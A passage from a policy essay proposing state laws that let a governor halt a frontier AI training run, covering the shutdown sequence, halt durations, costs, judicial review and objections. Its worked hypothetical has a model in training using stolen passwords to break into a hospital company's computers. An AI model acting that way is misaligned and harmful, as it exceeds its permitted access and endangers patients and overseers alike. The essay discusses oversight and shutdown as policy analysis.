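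The order should go first to the developer and the site operator, and to the utility only if neither confirms compliance by a deadline. California's order would be most useful against developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there but none of the largest campuses are in the state. Texas has the Abilene campus but neither headquarters, so its order would be most useful against the site operator.

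The order should require the designated computers to stop regardless of where their power comes from. As a fallback, the statute could let the governor order the gas supplier to stop deliveries to any on-site turbines, although a federal emergency order might conflict with that.

A safe shutdown needs a fixed sequence. Engineers would first cut the training cluster's connections to outside networks, then stop the run and save a sealed copy of the model for investigators. Then they would power down the chips in stages, at a speed the grid operator approved, and leave cooling and fire protection on. Because keeping a copy of a dangerous model is risky, the statute should forbid anyone to run it without permission. The order should leave other models at the campus running where possible, since customers such as hospitals may depend on them.

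#### How long it lasts

A longer halt should require stronger evidence. A campus that rents for $10 billion a year earns about $27 million a day, so a three-day halt costs about $82 million and a 30-day halt about $820 million. If the feared attack would do $1 billion in damage, the three-day halt is worth its cost if it has more than an 8 percent chance of preventing the attack, while the 30-day halt would need more than an 82 percent chance. These figures leave out deaths, which would justify acting on weaker evidence, and the losses of people who use the campus's services, which would require stronger evidence.

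A governor could therefore have the power to halt a run for 72 hours without anyone else's approval. A judge would have to approve any extension, up to 30 days in total, and only the legislature could extend the halt beyond that. The judge should hear the owner within the first 72 hours, in private if the evidence would help hackers. The judge should also have an independent expert to consult. The state should have to prove its case again at each stage.

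#### Who pays

The company that owns a campus often didn't train the model, so the statute could make the developer pay the site owner and other customers for their losses. It could make the state pay if a court found that the governor had no reasonable basis for the order. Governors might hesitate too long if the state always paid, and they would have less reason to be careful if it never did. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws, and a state could collect money for a compensation fund in the same way.

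#### Acting with other states

A developer that can move a training run to another state in two weeks could escape most of a 30-day halt. States could pass matching statutes under which one governor's written finding would be enough for another governor to issue a 72-hour order, though each governor would still decide separately. A formal agreement binding the states to act together might need the consent of Congress. California and Texas acting together could do more than ten states with no frontier developers or data center campuses.

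### One order from hour 0 to day 30

Suppose a state has passed this statute. A developer is training a model on 600 MW of computers at a 1 GW campus that another company owns. On-site turbines supply 300 MW.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The developer finds that the model has used stolen passwords to enter a hospital company's computers, and cuts the cluster's outside connections. |
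| Hour 5 | The developer reports the break-in to the state's emergency agency. |
| Hour 9 | After consulting a technical adviser, the governor signs a finding and orders the developer and the site owner to stop the run. |
| Hour 10 | Engineers save a sealed copy and power down the cluster over 30 minutes. The other 400 MW stays on. |
| Hour 13 | A state inspector confirms the shutdown. Without confirmation, the order would go to the utility and the gas supplier. |
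| Day 3 | A judge hears the owner's objections and extends the halt. |
| Day 14 | Outside evaluators report that the model learned the behavior late in training. |
| Day 20 | The judge lets the developer restart from an earlier copy, with tighter network controls. |
| Day 30 | The halt on the original copy ends unless the legislature extends it. |

At the same rent, 20 days without the cluster would cost about $330 million. The order works well here mainly because the developer noticed the break-in and reported it. If the hospital company had discovered it on day 10 instead, the model would have had ten more days to spread. At hour 9, the governor would also depend heavily on the developer's engineers, since few other people could interpret the model's records that quickly.

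The day-30 deadline could also cause problems, because the evaluators might still not know whether the sealed copy was safe, and the legislature might not be in session. The statute could call legislators back automatically on day 20, or keep the sealed copy offline for longer while letting the owner use the computers for other work. The second option would cost the owner very little, because the owner's income comes from using the chips.

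### Arguments for and against a standby statute

The best argument for passing such a law early is that legislatures are slow. The RAISE Act will take effect more than 18 months after New York's legislature first passed it, even though most of its duties concern paperwork. A state that waited for an emergency might have to negotiate a new law while the model kept running. Clear standards and prompt hearings would also make a halt easier to defend in court, and the state could rehearse the shutdown with developers, utilities and grid operators.

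Shutting down AI systems would also harm many people besides the developer. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that businesses relying on AI could lose service under the federal bill. A kill switch may also be hard for developers to build, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. Stopping one training run would disrupt far fewer customers than shutting down a released model, so a state law limited to training would avoid much of the lost service. However, it would not address a dangerous model already in public use.

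Developers might respond to a halt power by reporting fewer incidents. A company that expected a report to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars would be tempted to decide that a break-in didn't have to be reported. The federal bill treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a fine. A state could go further by limiting a company's liability to other companies if it reports promptly, and by imposing much larger penalties for concealment.

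A governor could also misuse the power to punish a company. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to the authority an earlier version of the act gave executive officials. The version that became law did not let those officials order a shutdown. The short list of triggers, the published finding and the early hearing would make abuse harder, but a governor could still do a lot of damage in 72 hours. Requiring a second signature, perhaps from a separately elected attorney general, would reduce that risk but delay the order by an hour or two.

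A standby statute would probably face more political resistance than the laws already in force. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) reported that NetChoice urged Hochul to veto the RAISE Act that year. Federal preemption would also be a risk. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and a standby statute with the same clause might not cover a model that the military uses.

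States' limited expertise is the hardest objection to answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce even its disclosure law. Judging within hours whether a model is dangerous is much harder than checking whether a company published a document. Illinois's audits may help, because from 2028 firms with expertise in frontier safety will have to examine developers every year. But an auditor paid by a developer would be a poor choice to advise the governor on shutting that developer down. A state would need its own experts on call, funded by fees on developers and already familiar with each company's systems. Several states could share one team, since each would rarely need it. Without such a team, a governor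 could reasonably order a 72-hour halt based on facts the developer had reported, but would have little basis for asking a judge to extend it.
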